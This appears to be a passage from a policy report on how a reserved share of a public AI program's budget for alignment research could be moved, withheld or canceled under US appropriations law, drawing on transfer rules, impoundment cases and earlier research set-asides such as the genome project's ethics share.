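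2. The department's comptroller checks whether the move needs prior approval from the congressional committees. It does if it uses the general transfer authority, affects an item of special interest to Congress, or exceeds a threshold.
3. For a transfer, the department determines that the move is in the national interest, and OMB, the President's budget office, approves the request.
4. The department sends the request to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and waits for their letters. If three committees approve $1 billion and the fourth approves only $200 million, it moves $200 million.
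5. For a transfer, OMB then formally releases the money for its new use.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, sets the reprogramming threshold for research at $15 million or 20% of a budget line, whichever is less. The threshold applies to the combined value of all moves into or out of the line, so the department can't avoid it by moving $10 million at a time.

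So the number of budget lines matters. If alignment had a single $3 billion line, the department could take at most $15 million without asking. If it had 100 lines of $30 million, the threshold for each would be $6 million, and the department could take up to $600 million in all. It would have to spread that money over at least 40 other lines, because the threshold also applies to the lines that receive it, but a large program might have that many.

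Agencies routinely take money from research budgets to cover other needs. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B* (2026) describes a June 29 request, mostly to cover personnel costs, that would take $207 million from Navy research and more than $266 million from Space Force research. The Pentagon justified some of its other proposed cuts by citing program delays. An alignment program that was slow to hire would be easy to cut for the same reason.

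The Department of Defense can move some money without the committees' prior approval. It calls these moves internal actions and normally uses them for bookkeeping changes that don't affect a program's substance. But the department's *Reprogramming and Transfer Action* (2026), an internal action from July, moved $23.8 million between classified programs, including $16.1 million out of research. According to the published form, the action changes the purpose for which Congress appropriated the money. The form doesn't identify the programs, so the public can't tell what research lost the funding.

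### Committee approval after *INS v. Chadha*

The committees' power to refuse a request is mostly customary. It comes from explanatory statements and the department's own regulations, not from statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists as an open issue how far the department regards prior approval as legally or practically binding.

Writing the committees' veto into a statute wouldn't solve the problem, because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The immigration service had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The House reversed that decision under a statute that let either chamber of Congress do so alone. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President. If one chamber can't overrule an official, neither can a committee, so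 a court would be very unlikely to stop a transfer just because a committee had objected.

Congress kept writing committee vetoes into laws anyway, and agencies have often complied. In 1984 President Reagan announced that he would disregard several of these clauses, including one that required the Appropriations committees' approval before NASA exceeded certain spending caps. The House committee threatened to repeal both the clause and NASA's authority to exceed the caps. NASA's administrator then offered to keep asking for approval informally, because fixed caps would have been worse for the agency.

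In *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, Bagenstos (2026) attributes this kind of cooperation to the same yearly budget pressure that leads agencies to follow committee reports. Because of that pressure, courts have seldom needed to intervene.

Congress can still require an agency to notify it before moving money, since a notice doesn't give a committee a veto. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* includes a case in which the Labor Department reprogrammed money without the advance notice its appropriations act required. The department reported that it had violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend more than the law makes available. The amount was only $498,095, but the missing notice made the spending illegal. However, the violation dated from September 2017 and the department didn't report it until October 2024, long after a training run would have finished.

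### The border-wall transfers

The clearest test of the committees' power came in 2019, when President Trump asked for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border and Congress provided $1.375 billion for fencing. On February 15, Trump signed the spending act and declared a national emergency. Over the following year, the administration took about $9.9 billion from the Defense Department.

| Date | Amount | Main sources | Authority |
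|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | $1.0 billion | Army personnel | General transfer authority |
| May 2019 | $1.5 billion | Aid to Afghan forces, missiles and other programs | General transfer authority and a similar one for war funds |
| September 2019 | $3.6 billion | 127 military construction projects | Emergency construction law |
| February 2020 | $3.8 billion | Aircraft, ships and National Guard equipment | General transfer authority and a similar one for war funds |

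The department couldn't spend Army pay directly on a wall, but another law allowed it to use its counter-drug account to build fences that block drug-smuggling routes. That account had far too little money for the wall, so the department transferred money into it from elsewhere. For the $3.6 billion in construction money, it relied on the emergency declaration instead.

The department notified the committees of the March transfer without asking for their approval. The Democratic chairs of the House Armed Services Committee and the House defense appropriations subcommittee wrote back to refuse it, but the department went ahead. Patrick Shanahan, the acting Secretary of Defense, told the Armed Services Committee that he knew the department might lose its transfer privileges as a result.

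The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and a coalition of border communities sued together, and several states brought their own case. They argued that the wall was not "unforeseen," since Trump had wanted it for years, and that Congress had already refused to pay for it. A federal judge in California agreed and blocked the spending. In July 2019, a divided Supreme Court allowed construction to continue during the appeal because it thought the government had made a sufficient case that these challengers had no right to sue over the transfer rules.

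The legal question was closer than the challengers' wins in the lower courts suggest. GAO decided in September 2019 that the counter-drug transfers were lawful. It reasoned that the request for military help had arrived after the Defense Department prepared its budget, and that Congress had never denied that department the money. The federal appeals court in California ruled in June 2020 that the transfers were unlawful.

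The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement. President Biden stopped construction in January 2021, and that July the Court threw out the lower-court rulings because circumstances had changed. The parties settled in 2023. The House of Representatives' own suit also ended without a final ruling on the transfers. The challengers had won in two courts on the meaning of the transfer rules, but the government had kept building for about 18 months.

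Congress's response was mild. For fiscal 2020, the committees cut the threshold for moving money without approval to $10 million, from $20 million for procurement and $15 million for operations. But the ceiling on general transfers was still $4 billion in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). By 2024 it was $6 billion, and the committees had raised the thresholds to $15 million. An official deciding whether to take money from alignment research could reasonably expect no serious consequences.

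### Setting a new baseline in 2025

In 2025 the department found another way to fund border operations. GAO's *Southern Border Security* (2026) reports that the department directed $1.74 billion to them while preparing its baseline report for that year. About 73% of the money came from maintenance of military buildings. The full-year stopgap funding law came with no explanatory statement dividing up the defense money. Officials said that the transfer and reprogramming procedures did not apply until the department submitted the baseline in May 2025, and that they had consulted Congress.

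After that, the department also used the ordinary procedures. In May 2025 it moved $447 million from a Navy working fund through the counter-drug account, nearly all of it to support immigration detention. In its report, GAO traces the money but does not rule on whether these moves were lawful.

GAO's *Application of the Purpose Statute and Antideficiency Act* (2026) found that the Energy Department, which runs many of the government's supercomputers, had reported "enacted" amounts for 2025 that differed from what Congress had appropriated. According to E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*, the discrepancies affected six offices and totaled hundreds of millions of dollars. GAO told the department to report a violation if it had spent more than the appropriated amounts.

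Suppose the AI program's $3 billion for alignment appeared only in an explanatory statement, and Congress then passed a full-year stopgap with no such statement. The program could list only $2 billion for alignment in its new baseline, and any later review would start from that figure. If the appropriations act itself had set the $3 billion as a minimum, that minimum would normally carry over into the stopgap.

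### Whether $1 billion could leave alignment

The table assumes the program has $9 billion in a single account, plans to spend exactly $3 billion on alignment, and wants to move $1 billion of that to training new models.

| Wording for alignment | Could it move? | Procedure | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion in a committee report | Yes | Reprogramming | Committees, if a statute or custom requires notice |
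| "up to $3 billion may be" | Yes | Reprogramming | Committees, if a statute or custom requires notice |
| "not less than $3 billion shall be" | No in a civilian agency; perhaps in the Defense Department | Transfer under the Secretary's general authority | OMB and Congress |
| "$3 billion shall be available only for" | No in a civilian agency; perhaps in the Defense Department | Transfer under the Secretary's general authority | OMB and Congress |

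In the first two rows, the Defense Department would by custom ask all four committees for approval, because $1 billion is far above the $15 million threshold. A civilian agency might only have to notify the Appropriations committees, or nobody outside the executive branch if no statute required notice. In either case, the director could lawfully go ahead over the committees' objections.

The last two rows are marked "perhaps" because the defense act allows transfers between appropriations "or any subdivision thereof," and the Secretary could argue that a $3 billion reservation is a subdivision. Supporters of alignment research could answer that a specific instruction to spend $3 billion overrides a general power to move money. It isn't clear who would win, and judging by the border-wall litigation, the training run might be over before a court decided.

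A drafter can remove the doubt by forbidding such transfers. The 2026 defense act already does this for some research projects. It gives legal force to tables of project-level changes in the explanatory statement and bars the Secretary from using the general transfer authority to move those amounts, except where a transfer is necessary to spend them properly.

But a program might not qualify for that protection. In the Hawaii radar case, similar provisions in earlier acts bound the department in only three of five years, because they covered a project only when Congress had given it more than the department requested. If the President asked for $3 billion for alignment and Congress provided exactly that, such a provision would not protect the money. Naming alignment research in the ban on transfers would be safer.

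### The case for flexibility

A complete ban on moving money could hurt alignment research too. Suppose the program budgets $400 million for alignment salaries in a research account but can hire only half the people it wanted. It could spend the remaining $200 million on chips for the researchers it has, but if the department pays for chips from a procurement account, the money would have to be transferred there first. The defense act's exception for spending money properly would probably allow this transfer, since the purpose stays the same.

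Needs also change faster than budgets. Officials begin preparing a federal budget more than a year before the money arrives, and in that time an AI developer may release several new models. If one turned out to be dangerous, waiting for four committees to approve more money for alignment could delay the work for months. A reform commission recommended in 2024 that Congress raise the Defense Department's reprogramming threshold for research to $25 million, partly so the department could respond faster to new threats.

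Moving money out of alignment can also be reasonable. A program with money about to expire and too few good alignment projects may do more good by paying for better security around its models. Congress could allow some of this without letting the director move the whole share. It could let the program add money to alignment freely but take out at most 5% a year, or $150 million of the $3 billion, and only after 30 days' public notice with a written reason.

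## Withholding the money: impoundment

An administration that wants less alignment research can let the money expire unspent instead of moving it elsewhere. This is a form of impoundment, in which the executive branch delays or withholds money that Congress has provided. In August 2025 and again in September 2026, the Trump administration used the end of the fiscal year to cancel money without a vote in Congress.

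### Where a dollar can stop

After the President signs an appropriation, OMB has to release the money before the agency can spend it. This step is called apportionment, and OMB usually does it by quarter, by project or both. An official who commits more than OMB has released violates the Antideficiency Act. The agency then invites applications, reviews them and signs awards, which are obligations. It pays the grantees later, often over several years, as they do the work.

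| Step | Who controls it | How the money can stop | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | OMB | OMB holds back some or all of it | In mid-May 2025, the federal library agency was still waiting for its release for that year |
| Call for applications | Agency | The agency publishes it late | The housing department invited applications for its fiscal 2025 counseling grants in March 2026 |
| Review | Agency | The agency stops holding review meetings | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published no notices of review meetings for almost six weeks in early 2025 |
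| Award | Agency | The agency signs nothing | Nearly all of the counseling money was still unawarded five days before it expired |
| Payment | Agency | The agency ends the grant | NIH ended more than 1,800 grants between February and June 2025 |

At most of these steps, the money can stop without anyone announcing a cancellation. The law requires OMB to publish its releases of funds, but OMB took the database of those releases offline in March 2025 and restored it that August after losing in court. While it was offline, GAO had to rely on public spending records and the information agencies chose to provide.

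### What the Impoundment Control Act allows

President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had provided for sewage treatment and other purposes. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the Act gives the President two ways to withhold money, both of which require a special message to Congress.

A deferral postpones spending. The President may defer money to prepare for contingencies, to save money when requirements change or operations become more efficient, or where another law specifically allows it. Disagreeing with the program is not a valid reason. If the chips for an alignment cluster arrived three months late, the President could defer the money for running it, but the deferral could not extend past the end of the fiscal year.

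In a rescission proposal, the President asks Congress to cancel the money, and may do so for policy reasons. The agency can hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. Days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days don't count, so the hold can last longer. The agency must then make the money available again unless Congress has passed a bill canceling it.

The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, whereas ordinary appropriations acts usually need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In July 2025, Congress canceled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting this way. Congress could therefore lawfully cancel money reserved for alignment research with one party's votes, even if reserving it had required support from both parties.

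Some delays, which GAO calls programmatic delays, don't count as impoundments. For example, an agency may need time to review applications or meet a legal requirement. But if a law requires the agency to spend certain money, the President may not withhold it, even after sending Congress a message.

GAO reviews each message, reports impoundments that the President has not disclosed, and can sue to force the release of the money. It sued in 1975 over $264 million in housing subsidies, and the administration released the money before the court ruled. But before suing, GAO must send Congress an explanation and wait through 25 days of session, so it can't sue in time if a President starts withholding money five days before it expires.

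### Two unlawful withholdings and a lawful pause

In 2025, NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States, ended grants to comply with executive orders against diversity programs. Its parent department also stopped submitting notices of grant review meetings for publication. NIH can't lawfully hold those meetings without notice, so for a time it could award few new grants. NIH committed $12.8 billion from February to June, down from $20.6 billion in the same months a year earlier, according to GAO's August 5 decision, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2025).

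The department answered that NIH had caught up, having held or scheduled 837 review meetings since late March, 186 more than in the same period of 2024. GAO replied that meetings alone don't show that NIH is committing money, and the department had given no figures for its commitments. The Act doesn't require agencies to spend at any particular rate, so GAO looks for evidence that an agency intended not to spend the money. It found such evidence at NIH because the agency had ended awards instead of postponing them. In 2017, by contrast, an energy research agency delayed new awards for a policy review but released nearly all of them within months, and GAO found that delay lawful.

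NIH went on to commit nearly all of its 2025 money by the end of September, partly by paying for several years of a grant at once, which meant the budget funded fewer new projects. An alignment program could do the same, so its spending total wouldn't show whether it had supported as many researchers as Congress expected.

The library case was more extreme. Congress had given the Institute of Museum and Library Services $294.8 million for 2025, and in March the President ordered it to shrink to the minimum the law required. The institute ended about 1,200 competitive grants and kept about 100. Its acting director testified that he had asked OMB for an amount based on a minimal staff. GAO calculated in its June 16 decision, *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025), that the cuts left about 19% of the $114.8 million intended for everything except grants to states. The administration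 had sent Congress no message, so withholding the money was a violation.

GAO found a second violation in the $180 million for state libraries. A formula in the law sets each state's amount, and the director must approve any state plan that meets the requirements. Even a special message would not have allowed the President to withhold that money.

A month later, GAO cleared the Interior Department, which had paused a $450 million water-recycling program for 30 days because of an executive order issued on President Trump's first day in office. GAO's *Department of the Interior* (2025) calls this a lawful programmatic delay because the pause was short, the department had wide discretion over projects, and it still planned to spend all the money. GAO relied on its 2021 decision that President Biden had lawfully paused construction of the border wall.

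Under these decisions, a new administration could probably pause an alignment program for a month to review its plans, but it could not lawfully cancel most of the grants and keep the money unless Congress agreed.

### The $4.9 billion pocket rescission

In a pocket rescission, the President sends Congress a proposal to cancel money so late that the money expires before the 45 days are over. For money that expires on September 30, that means any proposal sent after about August 16. On August 28, 2025, President Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion in foreign aid. It was the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years, according to the Associated Press report *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026).

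OMB argues that the Act lets the President withhold money for 45 days after sending a rescission proposal and sets no deadline for sending one. The White House therefore considers late proposals lawful, as Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports. The rules on deferrals support this reading, because Congress barred deferrals from lasting beyond the fiscal year but put no such limit on rescission proposals. On this view, the money lapses because of the expiration date that Congress chose. The administration can also cite precedent, since President Carter let money lapse in a similar way in 1977. Congress can still protect the money by passing a law to extend it.

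GAO argues that after the 45 days, the Act requires the agency to make the money available unless Congress has passed a bill canceling it, and the agency can't make the money available if it has expired. The 45 days give Congress time to decide, but the agency must still commit the money before its deadline, so a President has to send a proposal early enough for the agency to do that if Congress doesn't act. GAO also relies on the Act's history, since Congress passed it to stop Presidents from withholding money on their own, and on the Constitution. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a President can't cancel part of an enacted law alone. OMB's reading would let a President do so by sending a proposal late and waiting for the money to expire.

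GAO's reading seems stronger. If OMB were right, a President could each year cancel any expiring money still uncommitted in mid-August, and Congress could save it only by passing a new law, which the President could veto. But OMB has a real textual argument based on the difference between the rules for deferrals and rescissions, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

### What the Supreme Court decided

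Aid groups sued over the 2025 cancellation, and a federal judge in Washington ordered the administration to commit the money before it expired. The judge found that the administration's reading had "no support in the text" of the Act, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. The Supreme Court suspended the order on September 26, 2025, with three justices dissenting. The suspension let about $4 billion go unspent.

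The Court gave two main reasons. The administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act barred the groups' lawsuit, and the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. The Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful, and it said its order was not a final determination. But the money expired four days later, so the temporary order had much the same effect as a final one.

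The administration had argued that the Act sets up a dialogue between the President and Congress, in which private groups have no role. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the cancellations, points to a clause under which the Act does not affect anyone's claims or defenses in impoundment lawsuits. It also questions how a President can claim to be in dialogue with Congress after sending a proposal too late for Congress to act on it.

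The foreign-affairs reason would apply less clearly to a domestic research program, but an administration could still argue that its AI program is part of a contest with China and that courts should not tell it how to divide the money.

### The $810 million proposal of September 2026

The second pocket rescission was smaller but came even later. On September 25, 2026, five days before the money expired, the President proposed canceling about $810 million from 11 accounts. This time the targets were domestic, including health, education and housing programs. The House had already left Washington until after the November elections. OMB withheld the money by letter the same day.

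GAO replied on September 29. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concludes that the President could not withhold the money past the end of the fiscal year, "regardless of size." OMB director Russ Vought dismissed the opinion and called GAO "hyper partisan." White House officials have said they don't consider themselves bound by GAO because it is part of the legislative branch.

The housing money shows how the earlier steps can leave a program exposed to impoundment. Congress had provided $57.5 million for housing counseling. According to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the housing department invited applications on March 26, 2026, about a year after Congress funded the grants. It expected to fund roughly 175 organizations. The President's message later covered $56.1 million of the total.

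The League and nine other nonprofits sued on September 29, one day before the deadline. They argued that the administration was breaking budget law and punishing them for their views. Late on September 30, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the grants' expiration date, Hood-Nuño (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*. Cobb did not decide whether the cancellation was lawful. The government objected that a court can't override a deadline set by Congress, according to Miller in *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*.

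Courts have generally kept expiring money available only when someone sued before the deadline. An alignment group that learned of a cancellation on September 25 would therefore have five days to find lawyers and sue.

Seven states sued in California over the wider package. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) reports that an association of education grantees also sued in Washington over $24.9 million for programs that help the children of migrant workers. As of early October, no court had decided whether the 2026 cancellation was lawful.

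### GAO's next leader and the next spending bills

GAO's power to report impoundments and sue over them belongs to its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. The last term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown testified to the Senate in April 2026 as acting comptroller general (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

In November, Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy to Vought at OMB, to lead GAO (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). By law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends candidates, but a Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed that process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*).

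Ueland spent years as a senior Republican aide in the Senate and knows the budget process well. But if the Senate confirms him as comptroller general, he will judge whether OMB, which he helped to run, has withheld money legally. He could adopt OMB's view of pocket rescissions or decline to sue. A drafter who relies on GAO to protect alignment money therefore depends on one official's choices for 15 years.

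Ten recent impoundment decisions listed on GAO's website bear on Vought's complaint about bias. Four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed. This suggests that GAO does not automatically rule against the administration, though it doesn't show how GAO would have treated a Democratic President who did the same things.

Freking reports that Democrats were working on tighter wording in the fiscal 2027 spending bills to prevent further pocket rescissions. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, also condemned the 2026 cancellation. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that many Republicans agreed with some of the cuts but that he expected litigation over the process. Any new protection remains a proposal until the bills pass.

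### Where researchers can sue over a canceled grant

Suppose a university has a five-year, $5 million alignment grant and the program ends it after the first year. The university would normally ask a federal district court to rule the decision unlawful and restore the grant. Two Supreme Court orders from 2025 make this harder.

In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states challenged the cancellation of grants for training teachers. A district judge ordered the department to keep the grants going, but on April 4 the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. It reasoned that the law allowing district courts to review agency decisions probably doesn't let them enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. Such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. This rule matters for grants because a grant agreement resembles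 a contract.

The second case, *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, concerned some of the research grants in GAO's NIH decision. A judge in Massachusetts had ruled the cancellations unlawful and set them aside. On August 21, the Supreme Court let about $783 million in grants stay canceled while the case continued, again by five votes to four. A different five-justice majority left in place the judge's ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, the only member of both majorities, thought a district court could review the guidance but that the claims over the grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

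Researchers can defeat a policy in one court without getting back the grants they lost because of it. The Court of Federal Claims can award money, but it generally can't order an agency to restart a project. Courts also haven't settled whether every research grant counts as a contract in that court. The Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while the same party has another case pending elsewhere on the same facts, so a university may have to bring its cases one after the other, and compensation several years later won't keep a research group together.

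Both orders were preliminary, and some grantees have since won in ordinary courts. In September 2026, two district courts held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had unlawfully ended a $7 billion solar program (Biren 2026, *Two Courts, One Conclusion*). Congress had repealed the program and canceled its uncommitted money, but the EPA had already awarded the grants. The grantees waited about a year for these rulings. An appeals court upheld an injunction protecting $20 billion in climate grants, though the Supreme Court could soon take up that case (Guillén and Chemnick 2026, *Appeals court upholds injunction blocking EPA from axing $20B in climate grants*).

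Researchers who never received an award have no agreement to enforce in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Supreme Court's order on foreign aid suggests that the Impoundment Control Act may also prevent them from suing in district court. Alignment researchers employed by a government laboratory would probably be in the weakest position, because they would have no grant. They would depend on Congress or GAO to act for them.

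### The $3 billion in late September

Suppose the $9 billion AI program reserves $3 billion for alignment research, and the administration does not want to spend it. The amount it could withhold depends on the wording of the reservation, how long the money remains available, and how quickly the program commits it.

If the $3 billion appears only in a committee report and the program spends it on other AI research, GAO has no impoundment to report because no money was withheld. If the act reserves "not less than $3 billion," leaving that money unspent without a valid reason would be an impoundment. The President could still propose canceling the funds and withhold them for 45 days.

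A requirement to make specific payments would give stronger protection, as it did for the state libraries. Congress could write that the director "shall award $10 million each year to every qualifying alignment center." The President could not lawfully withhold that money, even with a message to Congress, but the program would have to pay mediocre centers as well as excellent ones. A requirement to commit the full $3 billion by a certain date would let scientists choose the projects. It might receive the same protection, but this is less certain because GAO's library decision concerned a formula.

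The wording mostly affects who would win a later dispute, while the pace of awards determines how much money is left to withhold. The table shows how much of the $3 billion would be uncommitted on the dates of the two pocket rescissions, assuming the money is available for one year.

| Pace of awards | Uncommitted on August 28 | Uncommitted on September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All by June 30 | $0 | $0 |
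| Evenly through the year | $271 million | $41 million |
| 60% by June 30, the rest evenly after that | $430 million | $65 million |
| All in the last five days of September | $3 billion | $3 billion |

The last row is plausible. If the alignment program had committed the same share of its money as the housing program did, about $2.9 billion would have been uncommitted on September 25.

The program doesn't fully control its pace, because it can't sign awards until OMB releases the money. If OMB released a quarter of the $3 billion every three months, the last $750 million would arrive on July 1, about six weeks before pocket rescissions become possible. A drafter could require OMB to release the whole amount early in the fiscal year, so that a delay would be obvious by winter rather than in September.

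An administration can't use a pocket rescission on money that never expires, but it can delay spending it for years. By July 2025, more than three and a half years after Congress created the water program, the Interior Department had signed awards for only $216 million of the $450 million. GAO still found no violation, partly because the department could spend the rest later. A two-year deadline gives little protection if the program waits until the deadline to use the money. Nearly all of the two-year money for the housing grants was still unawarded when the two years ended.

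Two-year money that the program must commit by June 30 of the first year is probably the least exposed to impoundment. If OMB or the agency misses that date, Congress and the courts have 15 months to respond before the money expires. The second year also helps if the program cancels a grant. If it cancels $1 billion of alignment grants in November, after the first fiscal year has ended, it can still award that money to other alignment researchers, whereas one-year money would already have expired.

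If a new program couldn't find enough good projects by June, it could fund several years of the good ones up front. NIH's use of advance payments left less money for other good applicants, but that would matter less in a field with more money than good proposals. The program would lose some freedom to change direction, and an administration could still try to end the grants. But the researchers would have signed awards to defend in court, which the housing groups did not have.

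## What earlier fixed shares in public research achieved

Governments have reserved parts of their research budgets for decades, and some of those shares are well documented. Congress set by law one percentage for research on the ethics of genetics and another for small businesses, and both still apply. NIH dropped a customary share for AIDS research after about 25 years. Britain protected its science budget but excluded most of the money for large facilities. The European Union announced that it had met a climate spending target, but its auditors later concluded that it had fallen about a third short.

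### The ethics share of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is the closest parallel to an AI program with money reserved for alignment, because it paid people to study its own consequences. Its planners knew that governments had used genetics to justify forced sterilization, and that insurers and employers might soon turn people away because of their genes. In October 1988 James Watson, the project's first head at NIH, announced that part of the budget would go to studying its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) puts NIH's share at 3% at first and 5% from 1991. The Energy Department, NIH's partner in the project, gave 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing, but later closed its program.

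Congress put NIH's share for ethics research into law in 1993. The U.S. Code requires the genome institute's director to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the amounts appropriated for its work, with no expiry date. If too few ethics proposals pass NIH's review, the director can certify this to two congressional committees, and the minimum then doesn't apply that year. A similar clause for alignment would answer the objection that a fixed share forces a program to fund weak proposals. The director alone would still decide whether there were enough good proposals, but would have to tell Congress in writing if there weren't.

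The institute takes the 5% from its extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the fiscal 2023 amount at $23.53 million. The institute's whole appropriation that year was about $663 million, and 5% of that would have been $33 million. The statute's phrase "amounts appropriated" could mean the whole appropriation, so using the smaller base may have cost ELSI researchers nearly $10 million that year.

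This case also gives some support to critics who expect a minimum share to become a maximum. Watson suggested in 1991 that ethics spending could reach 10% of the budget by 1996. Dolan and colleagues report that it was between 5.1% and 5.4% of the extramural budget every year from 2018 to 2021.

The money built an academic field. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) counts more than 600 funded projects in 35 years. Other countries copied the idea. In 2001, the Dutch government earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics program for such studies. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics, a company that had patented human genes. Many other people also worked for those outcomes, so nobody can say how much the 5% share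 contributed.

### Scholarship without control

The program's early critics doubted that it influenced policy. Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, judged that it supported academic research well but had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. A House committee had complained of the same problem in 1992 and wanted a federally chartered commission to make the policy instead (Human Genome News, *House Report Recommends Policy Commission for U.S. Human Genome Project*, 1992).

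Hanna's example was a test that tells healthy people whether they carry the gene for cystic fibrosis. The program's advisers held a workshop on it in September 1990 and asked for pilot studies before doctors offered the test widely. NIH invited applications in April 1991 and gave eight institutions a total of $1 million late that year, for work starting in 1992. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate was over. Hanna thought the results would help doctors counsel patients but would come too late to affect whether screening went ahead.

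The advisers, called the ELSI Working Group, also tried to influence policy directly. They asked the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law for three changes to its disability rules, and the agency made none of them.

In 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics, and its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, wanted the group to be independent of the genome center. He also called the split of 95% for sequencing and 5% for social consequences absurd, and suggested 50:50.

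Collins and an Energy Department official then commissioned a review. The joint NIH/DOE committee noted serious concerns about the working group's lack of resources and independence, and about staff who did not share essential information with it. The committee wanted the ethics research to stay inside the genome project, close to the science. But it thought a center built to sequence DNA was the wrong place to make policy for insurers and clinics, and recommended a new committee under the health secretary. The working group no longer existed by 1997, but the grants continued.

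Andrews later reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done." People who had worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the research. Whatever his motives, if research in his program found that a genetic test was harmful, nobody who sold or regulated the test had to respond.

Alignment research has an advantage over ELSI research here because engineers can build a better training method into the next model without any change in policy, whereas an essay on genetic privacy cannot improve a sequencing machine. But some of the most important alignment results would be warnings. If researchers paid from a reserved share found that a new model deceived its testers, the share would give them no power to delay its release. A legislature would have to grant that power separately.

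A guaranteed percentage also doesn't protect the staff who run a program. By May 2026, the genome institute had lost its communications staff and could not update its website. Its advisers thought it urgent to tell researchers that money for ELSI grants was still available.

### The small-business set-aside

The strongest fixed share in American research law is reserved for small companies. Under the Small Business Innovation Research program, any agency that spends more than $100 million a year on extramural research must spend a set percentage of it on small firms. Congress has raised that percentage several times, from 0.2% when the program began in 1982 to 3.2% in fiscal 2017. Agencies that spend over $1 billion must also fund a smaller program in which firms work with universities or other research institutions. The University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill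 into law* (2026) puts the total for both programs at more than $81 billion across more than 34,000 businesses, an average of about $2.4 million each.

Most agencies meet the spending requirement, but they took a long time to show it. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2014) called for more guidance and oversight, and a GAO (2016) follow-up found better compliance but continuing problems. The minimum for fiscal 2015 was 2.9%, ExecutiveGov reports. According to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2017), nine of the 11 participating agencies supplied the figures needed to check their spending, and eight of those nine had met the minimum. Thirty-three years after the program began, GAO could not tell whether the Environmental Protection Agency or the Defense Department, which funds more small-business research than any other agency, had complied.

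The trouble was the base used to calculate the share. The law sets the share as a percentage of what an agency obligates, or legally commits, for extramural research during the year. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, explains that the Defense Department instead reported what Congress had appropriated. If an agency receives $10 billion for outside research but commits only $9 billion by September, a 2.9% share is $290 million of the appropriation but $261 million of the obligations. The error can also go the other way when funds remain available for several years, because an agency can commit more in a year than it received for that year. Even an agency that uses the right measure doesn't know its exact base until the year is over, when it is too late to sign another award.

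An agency can also shrink its extramural base by doing more of its research itself. GAO considered taking the percentage from all research spending and noted that this would raise the requirement, most of all for agencies with large laboratories of their own. The difference would be large for a state AI project. If a program spends $9 billion on research, $8 billion of it in its own laboratory, a third of all its research spending is $3 billion, while a third of its extramural spending is about $333 million.

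Eligibility is easier to check for small-business awards than it would be for alignment grants. A company qualifies mainly because it is small, which an official can check by counting its employees, without judging whether its research serves a particular purpose. A legislature could similarly reserve alignment money for universities and nonprofits, but someone would still have to check that they were working on alignment.

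The program's main legal weakness is that its authority expires. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, while members of Congress were still arguing over changes, including tighter screening for foreign influence. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) reports that new awards stopped across the government. President Trump signed a renewal on April 13, 2026, and the programs now run until September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Bipartisan support and thousands of recipients did not prevent a gap of more than six months, and a small team of alignment researchers might not hold together that long without new grants.

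### NIH's 10% for AIDS research

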